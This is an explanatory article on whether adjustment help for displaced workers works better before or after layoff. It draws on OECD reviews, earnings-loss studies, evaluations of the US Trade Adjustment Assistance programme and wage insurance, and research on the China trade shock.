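# Does Help for Workers Do More Before or After Job Loss? Evidence from Trade and Technology Shocks

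## What counts as help before or after job loss, and why is it hard to compare them?

Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closes or shrinks, or abolishes the position, not because of anything the worker did. Cheap imports, new machines and exhausted mines can all cause it. *Back to work*, a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, draws on policy reviews of nine countries. It reports that 1% to 7% of workers with at least a year in their job are displaced each year.

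Adjustment policy consists of measures, either public or bargained between employers and unions, that help workers and places move from declining work to other work or compensate them for the loss. These measures are often combined. The OECD (2026), for example, recommended early intervention, retraining, job-search help and income support for workers at risk. A government that cannot afford all of these has to decide whether its money does more before or after workers lose their jobs. The spread of artificial intelligence has made that choice more urgent. Most of the evidence on it comes from trade shocks, plant closures and older waves of automation.

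### Five points at which help can start

Support before layoff goes to workers who still hold the threatened job, whether or not they have received notice. Support after layoff begins once the job has ended. Across these two categories, support can start at five points, which differ mainly in how much anyone knows about who will need it.

| When help starts | What is known by then | Tools that fit |
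|---|---|---|
| Before anyone can name a threatened worker | Only that some jobs will go | Adult education open to all, forecasts of skill needs, employer contributions that rise with layoffs |
| Once a group is visibly at risk | The industry, plant or occupation, but not the individuals | Retraining for another role, short-time work (a subsidy that keeps people on reduced hours), a more varied local economy |
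| In the notice period | Names and dates | Employment office on site, group counselling, job fairs, skills audits, paid leave to search |
| Early in unemployment | Who has lost a job, but not who will struggle | Unemployment benefit, job-search help, wage insurance |
| Late in unemployment, from about six months | Who has struggled | Intensive counselling, longer retraining, hiring subsidies, extended benefits |

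The notice period runs from the day a worker learns of the layoff to the last day of work. Wage insurance is a temporary payment that covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one.

Real programs don't fit the table's categories neatly. Officials in Michigan and Pennsylvania read the business press for signs of a coming closure and then contact the firm. At that point they know more than which group of workers is at risk, but not yet which individuals will lose their jobs. Sweden's job security councils, which employers fund through a payroll levy, begin advising workers during their notice period and continue after the job ends. Workers who start early in such a system may get more help in total, which would make it hard to separate the effect of starting early from the effect of getting more help.

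Starting help before a layoff can shorten the time a worker goes without a wage, even if the job search takes just as long. A worker who needs five months to find a job goes five months without a wage if the search begins on the last day of work, but only two if it begins three months earlier. The OECD adds that employers may favour applicants who still have a job, and that prospects worsen as unemployment lengthens. But it also warns that intensive help before the layoff can disrupt production and can go to people who would have found work on their own. Economists call spending on such people deadweight. A programme that starts before workers receive notice also creates deadweight by helping people who were never going to lose their jobs.

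### What a lost job costs

The standard measurement of earnings losses comes from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*. They had quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's workforce. They studied people with at least six years at one firm who left it between 1980 and 1986, when the firm had shrunk by 30% or more from its late-1970s peak. When a firm shrinks that much, few people leave because of poor performance, so most of these departures were probably displacements. They compared these workers with others who stayed with one employer throughout.

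In 1974–79, workers who left at the end of 1981 earned $2,804 a year less than those who stayed. In 1986 they earned $8,008 less, so their estimated loss is the difference, about $5,200 a year. Among all workers who left between 1980 and 1986, the loss was about 40% of previous earnings in the first year and still about 25% in the fifth, with little recovery after the third. Unemployment accounts for at most a quarter of what these workers stood to lose by retirement, and lower pay in later jobs accounts for the rest.

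These job losers were atypical, since workers with that much seniority made up about 18% of American displacements at the time. But Jacobson and colleagues also excluded the quarter of leavers who never again had earnings in the state's records, and including them would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points.

Newer estimates cover a broader group and show more recovery. In *Job displacement in high-emission industries*, Barreto, Fluchtmann and colleagues (2024) followed workers aged 18 to 50 through mass layoffs in 14 OECD countries, mostly between 2000 and 2019, and matched each to a similar worker who kept a job. High-emission industries (energy, heavy manufacturing, mining and transport) employ only about 7% of workers. In other industries, earnings fell by 52% in the first year and were still down 19% after six years, with an average loss of 29% over the period.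 In high-emission industries, the corresponding figures were 58%, 27% and 36%. Both studies try to estimate a causal effect, which requires assuming that the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel without the layoff. Mass layoffs make that assumption reasonable but don't guarantee it.

Earnings losses after a layoff vary widely between countries. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied one method to seven countries and found losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal three times as large as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer laid-off workers in the southern countries find new work. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, a summary from the Finnish economic research institute VATT, reports that about 20% of laid-off workers in the three southern countries have no job five years later,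 against 5% in the two Nordic ones. Barreto and colleagues found smaller losses in countries that spend more on job-search help and training, but this correlation covers only a handful of countries and is not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that Nordic policy explains the difference.

The reasons for lost earnings also change over time, which limits what early help can do. In the first year, the loss comes mostly from joblessness. Barreto and colleagues found that lower wages matter more later. *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) traces losses in Washington State during the Great Recession mainly to hourly wages that dropped at displacement and recovered slowly. Quicker job search can remove much of the joblessness, but it does not by itself restore the old wage. In Pennsylvania, even manufacturing workers who found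 a new job in the same narrow industry were 17% down in the fifth year, compared with 38% for those who left manufacturing. The OECD (2026) reports that regional employment often holds up in the medium term after import and technology shocks, but that displaced workers in the most exposed regions still bear substantial and persistent costs.

In the Pennsylvania records, workers' earnings began to fall below their expected path about three years before the layoff. The shortfall was about $1,000 in the last quarter before separation, compared with $1,600 a quarter in the fifth year afterwards. Temporary layoffs explain about half of this early decline. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) found in a working-paper version of the study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, that the workers who later lost their jobs were already falling behind colleagues in the same firm, probably because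 they had been temporarily laid off before. Help during the notice period therefore comes before the layoff but after a good part of the harm has begun.

### Why early and late recipients are not alike

Comparing the jobs that people ended up with after early or late help doesn't show which timing works better. Several factors bias the comparison, some toward early help and others toward late help.

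Motivation is one. Early programmes are often voluntary, and the person who signs up for a workshop while still employed may be the person who would have found a job fastest anyway. Late programmes have the reverse problem, because workers who find a job in the first few weeks never reach them. The Pennsylvania data give an idea of how strong this sorting is. Jacobson and colleagues compared weekly pay in the old and new jobs and found a median fall of 1.5% among workers who drew no unemployment benefit, 11.5% among those who drew it for less than 26 weeks, and 41% among those who drew it for 26 weeks or more. A programme that opens in week 26 meets the last group. (Long benefits may themselves have delayed some people's return to work, so not all of the difference need have been there at the start.)

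A hypothetical example shows how large this problem can be. A plant gives notice to 400 workers. Half are quick finders, who have an 80% chance of finding a job in any six months of searching while unemployed. The other half are slow finders, who have a 40% chance. Neither the early programme nor the late one changes anyone's chances. During the notice period, 150 quick finders and 50 slow finders enrol in the early programme. The late programme takes all the other workers who are still unemployed six months after the plant closes.

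| Group | Quick finders | Slow finders | In work six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early help, counted from the closure | 150 | 50 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| No early help, counted from the closure | 50 | 150 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Late help, counted from enrolment | 10 | 90 | 44 of 100 (44%) |

Early help appears to beat late help by 26 percentage points, but the whole gap comes from who enrols. Twenty points arise because quick finders volunteered for early help, and the other six because most of the remaining quick finders found jobs in the first six months, which took them out of the late group. If the early programme had also enrolled 40 people whom the owner later decided to keep, counting them as employed would raise its employment rate to 75%.

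Other distortions favour late help. Workers who left Pennsylvania firms at the end of 1981 averaged $15,669 in 1982 and $19,759 in 1986. If a programme had enrolled them in 1982, a before-and-after comparison of their pay could have shown a gain of about $4,000 even if the programme had no effect. Their 1986 pay was still about $2,100 below its 1974–79 level, even before allowing for the raises that workers who stayed at their firms got in the meantime. Early programmes can also look worse than they are because of who joins them. Germany's transfer companies take on workers from a mass layoff for up to a year and give them training and job-search help. Barreto and colleagues note that workers at higher risk of long unemployment are more likely to join, so a simple comparison with those who don't join would make the companies look less effective than they are.

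The Swedish councils report that about 90% of participants find a solution within nine months, mostly a new job, and the OECD thinks they are probably a key reason for Sweden's fast re-employment. Yet a later evaluation cited by Barreto and colleagues found no significant effect on the length of unemployment or on new wages, at least for blue-collar workers, though it did find that jobs were more stable. The placement rate would be high even without the councils if most participants were going to find work anyway.

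Researchers can compare early and late recipients of the same age, occupation and length of service, but this only partly adjusts for the differences between them. The OECD finds that much of the variation in workers' losses from displacement remains after accounting for many recorded traits. In a Swiss pilot with older jobseekers, even the counsellors who worked closely with them found it very hard to tell who would stay unemployed, so administrative records are unlikely to contain the information needed to predict it. Matching is more credible for measuring losses from a mass layoff, where the firm's collapse largely determines who loses their job, than for evaluating a programme that workers choose to enter.

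### Designs that avoid the problem

Early and late help are easier to compare when the timing varies for reasons unrelated to the worker. Random assignment is the cleanest way to ensure this. If a lottery had split the 400 workers in the example, each half would have had 100 quick and 100 slow finders. In each half, 60% would have found work within six months of the closure, so the comparison would have correctly shown that the early programme had no effect.

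Most trials, however, randomise something other than when help starts. In a New Jersey experiment that Jacobson and colleagues describe, officials required a random sample of people who had been out of work for more than four weeks to attend a job-search workshop, then referred a random part of that sample to training. This design separates the effect of one kind of help from another, but it doesn't vary when help starts. A test of timing would have to assign different start dates for the same help and track everyone from the same day, including those who found work before their start date.

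According to the OECD, rigorous evaluations of help before layoff are almost completely lacking, because staff typically offer it to everyone in a mass layoff at once, which leaves no comparison group. The OECD also makes the plausible conjecture that late starts are one reason for the poor results of American programmes, including Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal scheme for workers displaced by trade.

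Eligibility cut-offs can let researchers compare workers almost as if help had been assigned at random. American wage insurance for trade-displaced workers was available from age 50, and workers just under and just over 50 are otherwise similar, so a jump in outcomes at that age probably comes from the rule. This inference applies only to workers near the cut-off, and only if nothing else changes there and workers cannot choose which side they fall on. Researchers can study timing itself in the same way where a law grants longer notice to workers above a certain length of service.

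In some programmes, an official decides who gets help, and some officials approve applications more readily than others. If an office assigns cases in rotation, similar workers can get different decisions depending on which official handles their case. Researchers can then compare everyone assigned to a lenient official with everyone assigned to a strict one, whether or not they received help. The estimate applies to borderline cases, where the assignment changed the decision. It is not valid if lenient officials also help applicants in some other way, such as by deciding faster.

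## What did Trade Adjustment Assistance achieve by helping workers after layoff?

The two main studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reach nearly opposite conclusions, so it is not clear whether the programme's results were poor. The OECD suspects that late starts help explain what it regards as poor results, and the programme did often start late by half a year or more.

Congress created TAA in 1962. President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and argued that the federal government should bear part of the cost for people hurt by imports. No group of workers won approval until 1969. Congress relaunched the programme in 1974 and later revised it several times. Petitions filed between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and the Department of Labor approved about 63% of them, as Hyman reports in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018).

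Under the 2002 rules, TAA paid for training that could last more than two years. Workers in full-time training could also receive income support equal to their unemployment benefit. Together, the two benefits could last up to 104 weeks, or 130 for workers who needed remedial classes. Some workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead.

### From petition to classroom

Three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre could start a case by petitioning the Department of Labor. An investigator in Washington then had to decide whether imports had cut the firm's sales or the firm had moved production abroad. From 2002, suppliers and customers of such firms could qualify too. Approval, called certification, usually covered everyone who lost a job at the plant from a year before the petition until two years after the decision.

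State officials next asked the employer for a list of workers' names and wrote to each of them. Workers who answered went to a local office, where staff checked their individual eligibility. Anyone who wanted training then had to choose a course, get it approved and wait for a place. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that about half of eligible workers received a substantial service. Among those who never applied, 36% had found a job and 38% knew too little about the programme or how to apply.

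In *Understanding the Employment Outcomes of Trainees in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Berk (2012) found that the median trainee enrolled 22 weeks after claiming unemployment benefit. A small group of very late starters raised the average to 32 weeks.

Waiting for Washington to certify plants caused only part of the delay in starting training. Workers whose plant was already certified when they lost their jobs still took 27 weeks on average to enter training, compared with 33 weeks if the certificate came within six months of the job loss and 46 weeks if it came later. Even if certifying every plant in advance had cut everyone's wait to 27 weeks, the overall average would have fallen by only about five weeks. The rest of the delay came from workers taking time to decide, offices approving courses, and colleges having fixed term dates or no free places. Berk mentions a two-year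 college in Wisconsin with waiting lists of up to two years for required nursing courses.

### Deadlines that rarely applied

Congress tried to speed up the program in 2002. It gave the Labor Department 40 days to decide on a complete petition. It also required workers to enrol in training within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of leaving their job, whichever came later, or lose their income support.

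Even a case that met every deadline could be slow. Suppose a worker loses her job on 1 January and her union files a petition on 1 April. The department takes its full 40 days and certifies the plant on 11 May. Her deadline for entering training is 6 July, almost 27 weeks after the layoff. If the union had waited a full year to file, as the law allowed, the deadline would have been more than 65 weeks after the layoff.

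Until 2009 the department consistently met the 40-day rule, and state staff told the evaluators that quicker decisions let them bring workers into services sooner. The enrolment deadline had much less effect because states widely waived the training requirement, partly to protect workers' benefits. D'Amico and Schochet concluded that the waivers had almost entirely cancelled the deadline. Consistent with this, Berk found that workers took an average of 27 weeks to enrol, although those at a plant that was already certified would normally have had to enrol within 16.

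Some state officials complained that the deadline rushed workers into choosing a course, a reasonable worry given that only 37% of occupational trainees who had a job in the fourth year were working in the field they had trained for. But there is little evidence that choosing carefully delays training. Trainees who received counselling about their options entered training after 30 weeks on average, compared with 33 weeks for those who did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Trainees who had a career assessment were more likely to find work in their field. These findings are only correlations, and because waivers were so common, TAA's record can't show what a binding deadline would do.

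In 2009 Congress extended the deadline to 26 weeks after certification or job loss, again whichever came later. For the worker in the example, that moves the last date for enrolling from July to November. State staff welcomed the change because it gave people time to test the job market before committing to a course. But it came during a deep recession, when some claimants could draw unemployment benefit for up to 99 weeks. Some of them put off training, missed the deadline and lost their trade income support.

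Certified petitions meanwhile rose from about 350 a quarter to more than 700. The department fell behind on its 40-day limit and took about six quarters to return to near-normal speed. The longer certification took, the harder it was for states to get lists from employers and find the workers. Community colleges were also turning people away. A programme that approves help plant by plant is likely to be slowest when there are the most layoffs.

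### Closed since July 2022

TAA stopped accepting new groups of workers on 1 July 2022, when a termination clause in a 2015 law took effect. Workers already receiving benefits could keep them, but those still employed at a certified plant on that date got no TAA benefits when they were later laid off. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) lists about 1,925 Electrolux workers in Tennessee and 1,300 Tenneco workers in Ohio in this second group. By March 2025 the department also held 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it had no power to investigate.

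Congress has not reopened the programme, but it has continued to fund benefits for existing participants (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In March 2026 Representative Linda Sánchez introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), which would renew TAA for seven years, but LegiScan lists no action since the House referred it to committee that same day. A Senate bill from October 2026, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, would overhaul unemployment benefits and pay "transition wages" for retraining, but its table of contents lists no section reviving TAA.

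### The official evaluation

The Department of Labor commissioned two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates (SPR), to evaluate TAA as it ran under the 2002 law. Eligible workers had a legal right to the benefits, so the evaluators could not assign them by lottery. They drew participants from petitions certified between November 2005 and October 2006, in states with almost 90% of eligible workers. They matched these participants to people who had claimed unemployment benefits in similar places at about the same time but did not qualify for TAA. The two groups closely resembled each other in age, schooling, health, previous pay and length of service, though they may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

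Two-thirds of participants took some training, against 27% of the comparison group, and participants spent about eight times as many weeks in class. In the first two years, they worked and earned significantly less than the comparison group. Economists call this the lock-in effect. People in training search less for work and are less likely to hold a job. Later gains are supposed to make up for the lost work and earnings, and in most evaluations of this kind they begin soon after the course ends.

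By the fourth year, TAA participants had barely caught up with other claimants. They worked about as many weeks as all matched claimants but earned about $3,300 less. Compared with only those claimants who had used up their regular unemployment benefit, they worked about three weeks more and earned about the same. The evaluators treat these results as lower and upper bounds on TAA's effect. The first comparison understates the effect because many claimants found work within weeks, while the second overstates it because claimants who used up their benefit had all struggled to find work.

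Outcomes differed greatly between some groups of participants. About half of participants drew income support without taking TAA-funded training, and their employment and earnings stayed below the comparison group's throughout the four years. Some of them had received training waivers because they expected to retire. Younger participants caught up with the comparison group during the third year, but older ones did not.

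D'Amico and Schochet put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Participants bore $26,837 of this because the extra benefits did not make up for their lower earnings, and the rest of society bore the other $26,965. To gain overall during their lifetimes, participants would have needed to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement, or $757 a year more than the group that had used up its benefits.

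That estimate is sensitive to the timing of the 2008 recession and the length of the follow-up, neither of which the evaluators could control. About half of the trainees finished their courses after the recession had begun, while many people in the comparison group had gone back to work before it. Four years is a short time to judge training that started more than half a year after the job loss and lasted 79 weeks on average. The calculation also leaves out the programme's political purpose. The evaluators say that TAA's benefits would exceed its costs if it made free-trade laws even a little easier to pass.

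### Did quick starters do better because they were quick?

Berk's study, part of the same evaluation, compared trainees with one another, adjusting for age, schooling, previous job, local economy, field of training and other factors.

| Weeks from unemployment claim to training | Weeks worked in fourth year | Earnings in fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 41.1 | $21,044 |
| 13–25 | 38.7 | $18,901 |
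| 26–38 | 34.9 | $16,635 |
| 39–51 | 35.6 | $17,319 |
| 52 or more | 32.9 | $15,653 |

Trainees who enrolled within 13 weeks worked about eight weeks more in the fourth year than those who waited a year or more, and they earned about $5,400 more. Berk stresses that this is a correlation. Motivated people may have enrolled faster, though the bias could also run the other way if those with the worst prospects were the first to see that they needed a new trade.

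Part of the gap arises because trainees who start later have less time to settle into work before the fourth year. A trainee who starts an average 79-week course in week 10 finishes in week 89, well over a year before the fourth year begins, while one who starts in week 60 finishes only about four months before it. Among the slowest starters, 31% were still in training during the fourth year, compared with 22% of the fastest. When Berk adjusted for time since training, a significant association remained.

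Using the date of certification probably does not solve the problem, even though it shifted entry into training by almost 20 weeks and workers had little control over it. Workers from the first round of layoffs at a plant usually had to wait for a certificate, while those from later rounds already had one. Firms tend to keep their more productive workers longest, so the two groups probably differed from the start.

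### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators in the Washington office with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. This comparison is more convincing because the Labor Department assigned petitions largely by caseload, so which investigator a worker got was largely a matter of chance.

Hyman linked petitions to earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Because investigators often specialised, he compared cases within the same industry. A worker whose investigator had an approval rate 10 percentage points higher was about 6 points more likely to get TAA. Earnings before the layoff did not differ between workers with more and less lenient investigators, which supports the comparison. Leniency was also unrelated to an investigator's caseload or time in the job.

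Workers who got TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained, but ten years after the decision they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not get it. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from being employed more of the time. The yearly advantage was largest soon after training and shrank to nothing by the tenth year. Hyman suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that employers wanted only for a time, because the gains faded in states where training was short and TAA had no measurable effect on formal education.

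Sánchez's office cites the $50,000 to argue for renewal in *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026), without mentioning that the yearly gains faded. The figure is also not a net gain to society. Hyman estimates that TAA spent about $10,000 a year on training and $15,000 a year on income support for each participant, or $50,000 over two years. After also counting the earnings that workers gave up, Hyman estimates an annual return of 0% to 9.1%, and considers this a lower bound because many approved workers never used the programme.

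The evaluators found no clear gain, while Hyman found a large one. The recession probably accounts for some of the difference, since the evaluation covers people who lost their jobs mostly in 2005 and 2006, while Hyman's records run from 1990 to 2011. The length of follow-up can't fully explain the difference, because Hyman's gains appear as soon as training ends and so should have been visible in the evaluation's fourth year.

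The choice of comparison group probably matters more. When Hyman compared workers with and without approval, adjusting for a few basic differences, those with TAA earned $964 a year less after training. The comparison between investigators, which used the same records, showed a large gain instead. This suggests that workers who qualified for TAA had worse prospects to begin with, in ways that earnings records miss. The evaluators matched workers on many more traits, so the bias in their results may be smaller, but it would still understate TAA's effect on earnings.

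The two studies also cover different workers. The evaluators studied participants from the whole range of certified plants, while Hyman's estimate applies to borderline cases. His sample leans towards stand-alone manufacturing plants and leaves out workers who earned $50,000 or more. The effect on the workers he studied may differ from the effect on workers whom imports plainly displaced. Hyman's design is the stronger one for testing whether TAA raised earnings.

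### Wage insurance from age 50

TAA also offered wage insurance, which did not require training. A worker aged 50 or over who took a new job at lower pay could receive up to half the difference for up to two years, with a cap of $10,000 for most of the period since 2009. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same two age groups among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied.

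Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. The effect had faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, which is about a quarter of what workers just under the age limit earned over the same period. They earned more mostly because they found work sooner, spending nearly four months less out of work. They did not end up in lower-paid jobs and were no more likely to change industry. Higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefit more than covered the programme's cost, although that might not hold if a much larger programme led subsidised workers to take jobs that others would have filled.

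Workers just under 50 could still use the rest of TAA, so the study measures what wage insurance adds to an offer of training and income support. The comparison favours wage insurance over four years because many of the younger workers spent the early part of that period in class. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of 2,030 workers in Virginia, suggests that the advantage does not last. Workers aged 50 to 54 were more likely to have a job than those aged 45 to 49 for about three years after job loss, but after that their employment was equal or slightly lower.

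Wage insurance pays out only after a worker has found a job, so it arrives later than most other help. But it can change behaviour from the first day of the search, provided people know about it and have time to use it. The original 2002 version required workers to find a job within 26 weeks and barred anyone who had already started TAA training, and few people used it. A Canadian trial with the same 26-week limit had modest results, mainly because participants could not find suitable full-time work in time. Congress dropped the US limit in 2009.

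### How much could an earlier start have added?

A rough calculation shows how much the OECD's conjecture could explain. If removing the whole 32-week delay had put each trainee back in work 32 weeks sooner, at the $21,044 a year that the fastest starters earned, the gain would have been about $13,000 per trainee. That is roughly a quarter of the net social cost that the evaluators estimated. The gain would be larger if long waits also damage skills or confidence, and smaller if trainees did some paid work while they waited. Late starts probably made TAA more expensive, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for the evaluation's poor result.

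Hyman's findings also suggest that help can still work after a layoff. The study includes only people who had lost their jobs before the department ruled on their petition, and approval raised their earnings for most of a decade.

TAA offers almost no evidence on how the same people would have fared with help before the layoff. It allowed training before layoff from 2009, but very few workers took it up. Berk's fastest group started training within 13 weeks of claiming benefit. Its lead over those who started in the following 13 weeks is not statistically significant, though the contrast with people who waited at least half a year is clearer. Extending that pattern back into the notice period would be guesswork, partly because people who train while still employed keep a wage that Hyman's trainees had to do without, and partly because training at that point risks more deadweight.

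## Would earlier help have softened the China shock?

TAA's slowness and limited reach mattered most after 2000, when imports from China surged in what economists call the China shock. Chinese goods rose from 0.7% of manufactured goods sold in the United States in 1991 to 2.0% in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007, then levelled off. China had been opening its economy since the early 1990s, and in 2001 it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members. Many American makers of furniture, textiles and electronics could not compete with the imports.

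Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, estimate that the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and that it accounted for about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment. These figures are hard to reconcile, because Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll counts show a total fall of roughly 3.4 million, a quarter of which is under 900,000. MIT's *Q&A* with Autor gives a loss of 1 million manufacturing jobs by 2011, or 2.4 million jobs including other sectors. The often-quoted 2 million is therefore at the high end for manufacturing.

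### How economists measure an area's exposure

The estimates come from comparing commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where people both live and work. An area's exposure depends on what its workers made before the imports arrived:

*Exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs) × (the rise in Chinese imports of its goods ÷ the size of the US market for them)*

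Market size is American firms' shipments plus imports, minus exports. Suppose Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 20% of the US furniture market, and no other imports change. An area with 10% of its workers in furniture has an exposure of 2 percentage points, and one with 1% has 0.2 points.

American imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would also help local factories. To isolate China's part, the researchers predict each industry's import growth from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, such as Denmark and Japan. They also hold constant manufacturing's share of local jobs, so in effect they compare a furniture town with a town that makes something China did not export.

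This design supports causal claims about differences between areas. It leaves out effects that were the same in all areas, including lower consumer prices, so it cannot by itself give the shock's total national effect.

### Losses that outlasted the import surge

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed 722 commuting zones to 2019, nine years after the surge had levelled off. Manufacturing employment, as a share of working-age adults, fell 1.18 percentage points more in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. About 80% of the effect on manufacturing had appeared by 2007.

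Other sectors replaced few of the lost jobs. On average across the data sources, about 86% of the fall in manufacturing employment translated into a lower share of adults in work. Income per person also fell, and the estimates imply that by 2019 it was about 1.8% lower in the more exposed of those two areas than in the other, though this figure is only marginally significant. Government payments replaced little of the lost income, and most of the increase in payments came through Social Security and Medicare.

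The authors attribute 55% of the fall in manufacturing's share of employment in the average area to Chinese imports. That figure comes from scaling a local comparison up to the whole country, so it is less certain than the comparison. In a published comment, Bertrand (2021) treated the shock's role in the national decline and the lasting damage to the most exposed communities as separate questions.

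### The places recovered, but many of the workers did not

In *Places versus people* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used payroll records from 43 states to follow individual workers as well as areas. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, a shock that at least 36% of manufacturing workers faced.

| Percentage-point change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
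| Manufacturing jobs, relative to the 2000 working-age population | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, relative to the same population | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, relative to the same population | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age adults in work | −1.4 | just over −1 |

Exposed areas ended up with more jobs but a smaller share of adults in work, because their populations grew faster than employment. The evidence on population is unsettled, though. The 2021 article found small population losses and fewer immigrants in exposed areas, while the 2025 chapter found population gains and more immigrants. Both found that the share of adults in work was still depressed in 2019.

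The new jobs were mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and about 60% of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. They went largely to people who had not been working in the area in 2000, many of them women, graduates, immigrants and US-born Hispanics who were still children then.

Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, the employment rate was almost 1 percentage point lower by 2010 for each standard deviation of exposure to the China shock, though most of that gap had closed by 2019. With the same increase in exposure, they were 2.5 points more likely to have moved into other work nearby and 1.6 points less likely to be working in another area. Those who started in the lowest-paid third lost the most employment and became less likely to move into well-paid jobs, while those who started in the best-paid third had nearly caught up by 2019.

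In their 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues attribute 56% of the long-run decline in manufacturing employment to a fall in the number of young people entering it. Most existing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly. Help that begins with a layoff notice or the layoff itself would not have reached the young people who were never hired or the workers who kept their jobs on worse terms.

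### Help that came late and help that never came

TAA was small compared with these job losses. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, compares the loss of up to 2 million jobs with TAA's reach in 2004–2006, when it covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At those rates, TAA would have covered about 910,000 workers over the seven years from 2000 to 2007, and fewer than 350,000 would have entered training.

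The comparison is rough, partly because TAA also covered workers hurt by imports from other countries, which makes its reach look greater than it was. Some of the lost jobs were also vacancies that firms never filled, so fewer people were displaced than the job count suggests. If the true loss was nearer 1 million, coverage on paper looks almost adequate, but training reached at most about a third of that number.

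Much of the gap arose after workers were certified. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Baicker and Rehavi, 2004) reports that the Labor Department certified about 145,000 workers in 2001, but only 33,000 took up benefits. Other workers lost their jobs at plants for which nobody filed a petition, or in service firms, which TAA did not cover until 2009. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), a summary of the 2021 article, quotes the authors' judgement that TAA's effect on income per person in exposed areas was "vanishingly small". A programme that few people join can have that result even if it helps its participants a good deal.

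Help also came late. Berk found that trainees waited an average of 32 weeks to start. Congress did not extend TAA to service workers or allow training before layoff until 2009, when most of the manufacturing losses had already happened. Certifications peaked at about 280,000 in the 2010 fiscal year, partly because of the recession, as the import surge was levelling off.

Hyman's estimate implies that a worker who never got help missed out on about $50,000 in earnings over ten years, almost four times the roughly $13,000 that an average trainee lost by waiting. But helping another worker costs more than starting a trainee sooner, because it means paying for a whole course and income support, while an earlier start might cost little beyond extra staff. Both estimates come from particular groups of workers, so the ratio is only a guide.

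Starting earlier might also have enrolled more people. Workers are easiest to find while they are still at the plant, and many who never applied for TAA knew too little about it. But meeting workers on site would not have helped those whose plants were ineligible.

### What could anyone have known in 2000?

The places at risk were fairly easy to identify. Calculating exposure requires only data on where industries were located, which officials had, and a list of the goods China was likely to export. Autor and colleagues (2021) describe the shock as "in some sense forecastable", because China had abundant labour and the American industries it threatened were already ageing. Of the 38 areas where they estimate the largest falls in employment, 33 had more than a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing in 2000. In 33 of the 38, fewer than a fifth of working-age adults were college graduates.

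The size of the shock was much harder to foresee. If China's share of the US market had kept growing by the same number of percentage points each year as in the 1990s, it would have reached about 3% in 2007. At the same percentage growth rate as in the 1990s, it would have reached about 4.5%. The actual figure was 7.9%.

Few economists expected lasting local damage either. Standard models assumed that workers would move to other industries or regions, which would spread the loss thinly. Studies published much later found that the import surge from Japan between 1975 and 1985 had no overall effect on local employment rates, so that episode would not have given economists reason to worry. There was contrary evidence by 2000. For example, Jacobson and colleagues had found that displaced workers' earnings stayed low for years, and other research had shown that less-educated workers rarely leave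 declining areas. Policymakers could have combined these findings, but hardly anyone did.

A list of exposed areas would also have included some that needed little help. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, was highly exposed because it made computer hardware, yet its high-wage employment outside manufacturing grew so fast that Autor and colleagues excluded it from their 2025 analysis as an outlier. Spending as much per exposed worker there as in a furniture town would have sent a lot of money to people who would have done well without it.

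### Ten years' warning for the textile industry

Textile and clothing workers had a clearer warning than most. Since 1974, rich countries had limited imports from poorer ones through quotas under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement. In the trade deal that created the WTO, governments agreed to remove those quotas in four stages, in 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2005, so a mill owner could have known the final date ten years ahead.

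Governments mostly used the time to delay the change. Each importing country chose which products to free from quotas at each stage, and the United States and the European Union kept quotas until 2005 on most of the products where they actually limited imports. When Chinese shipments jumped after that, both negotiated new temporary limits, so firms and workers who had doubted the deadline were partly right.

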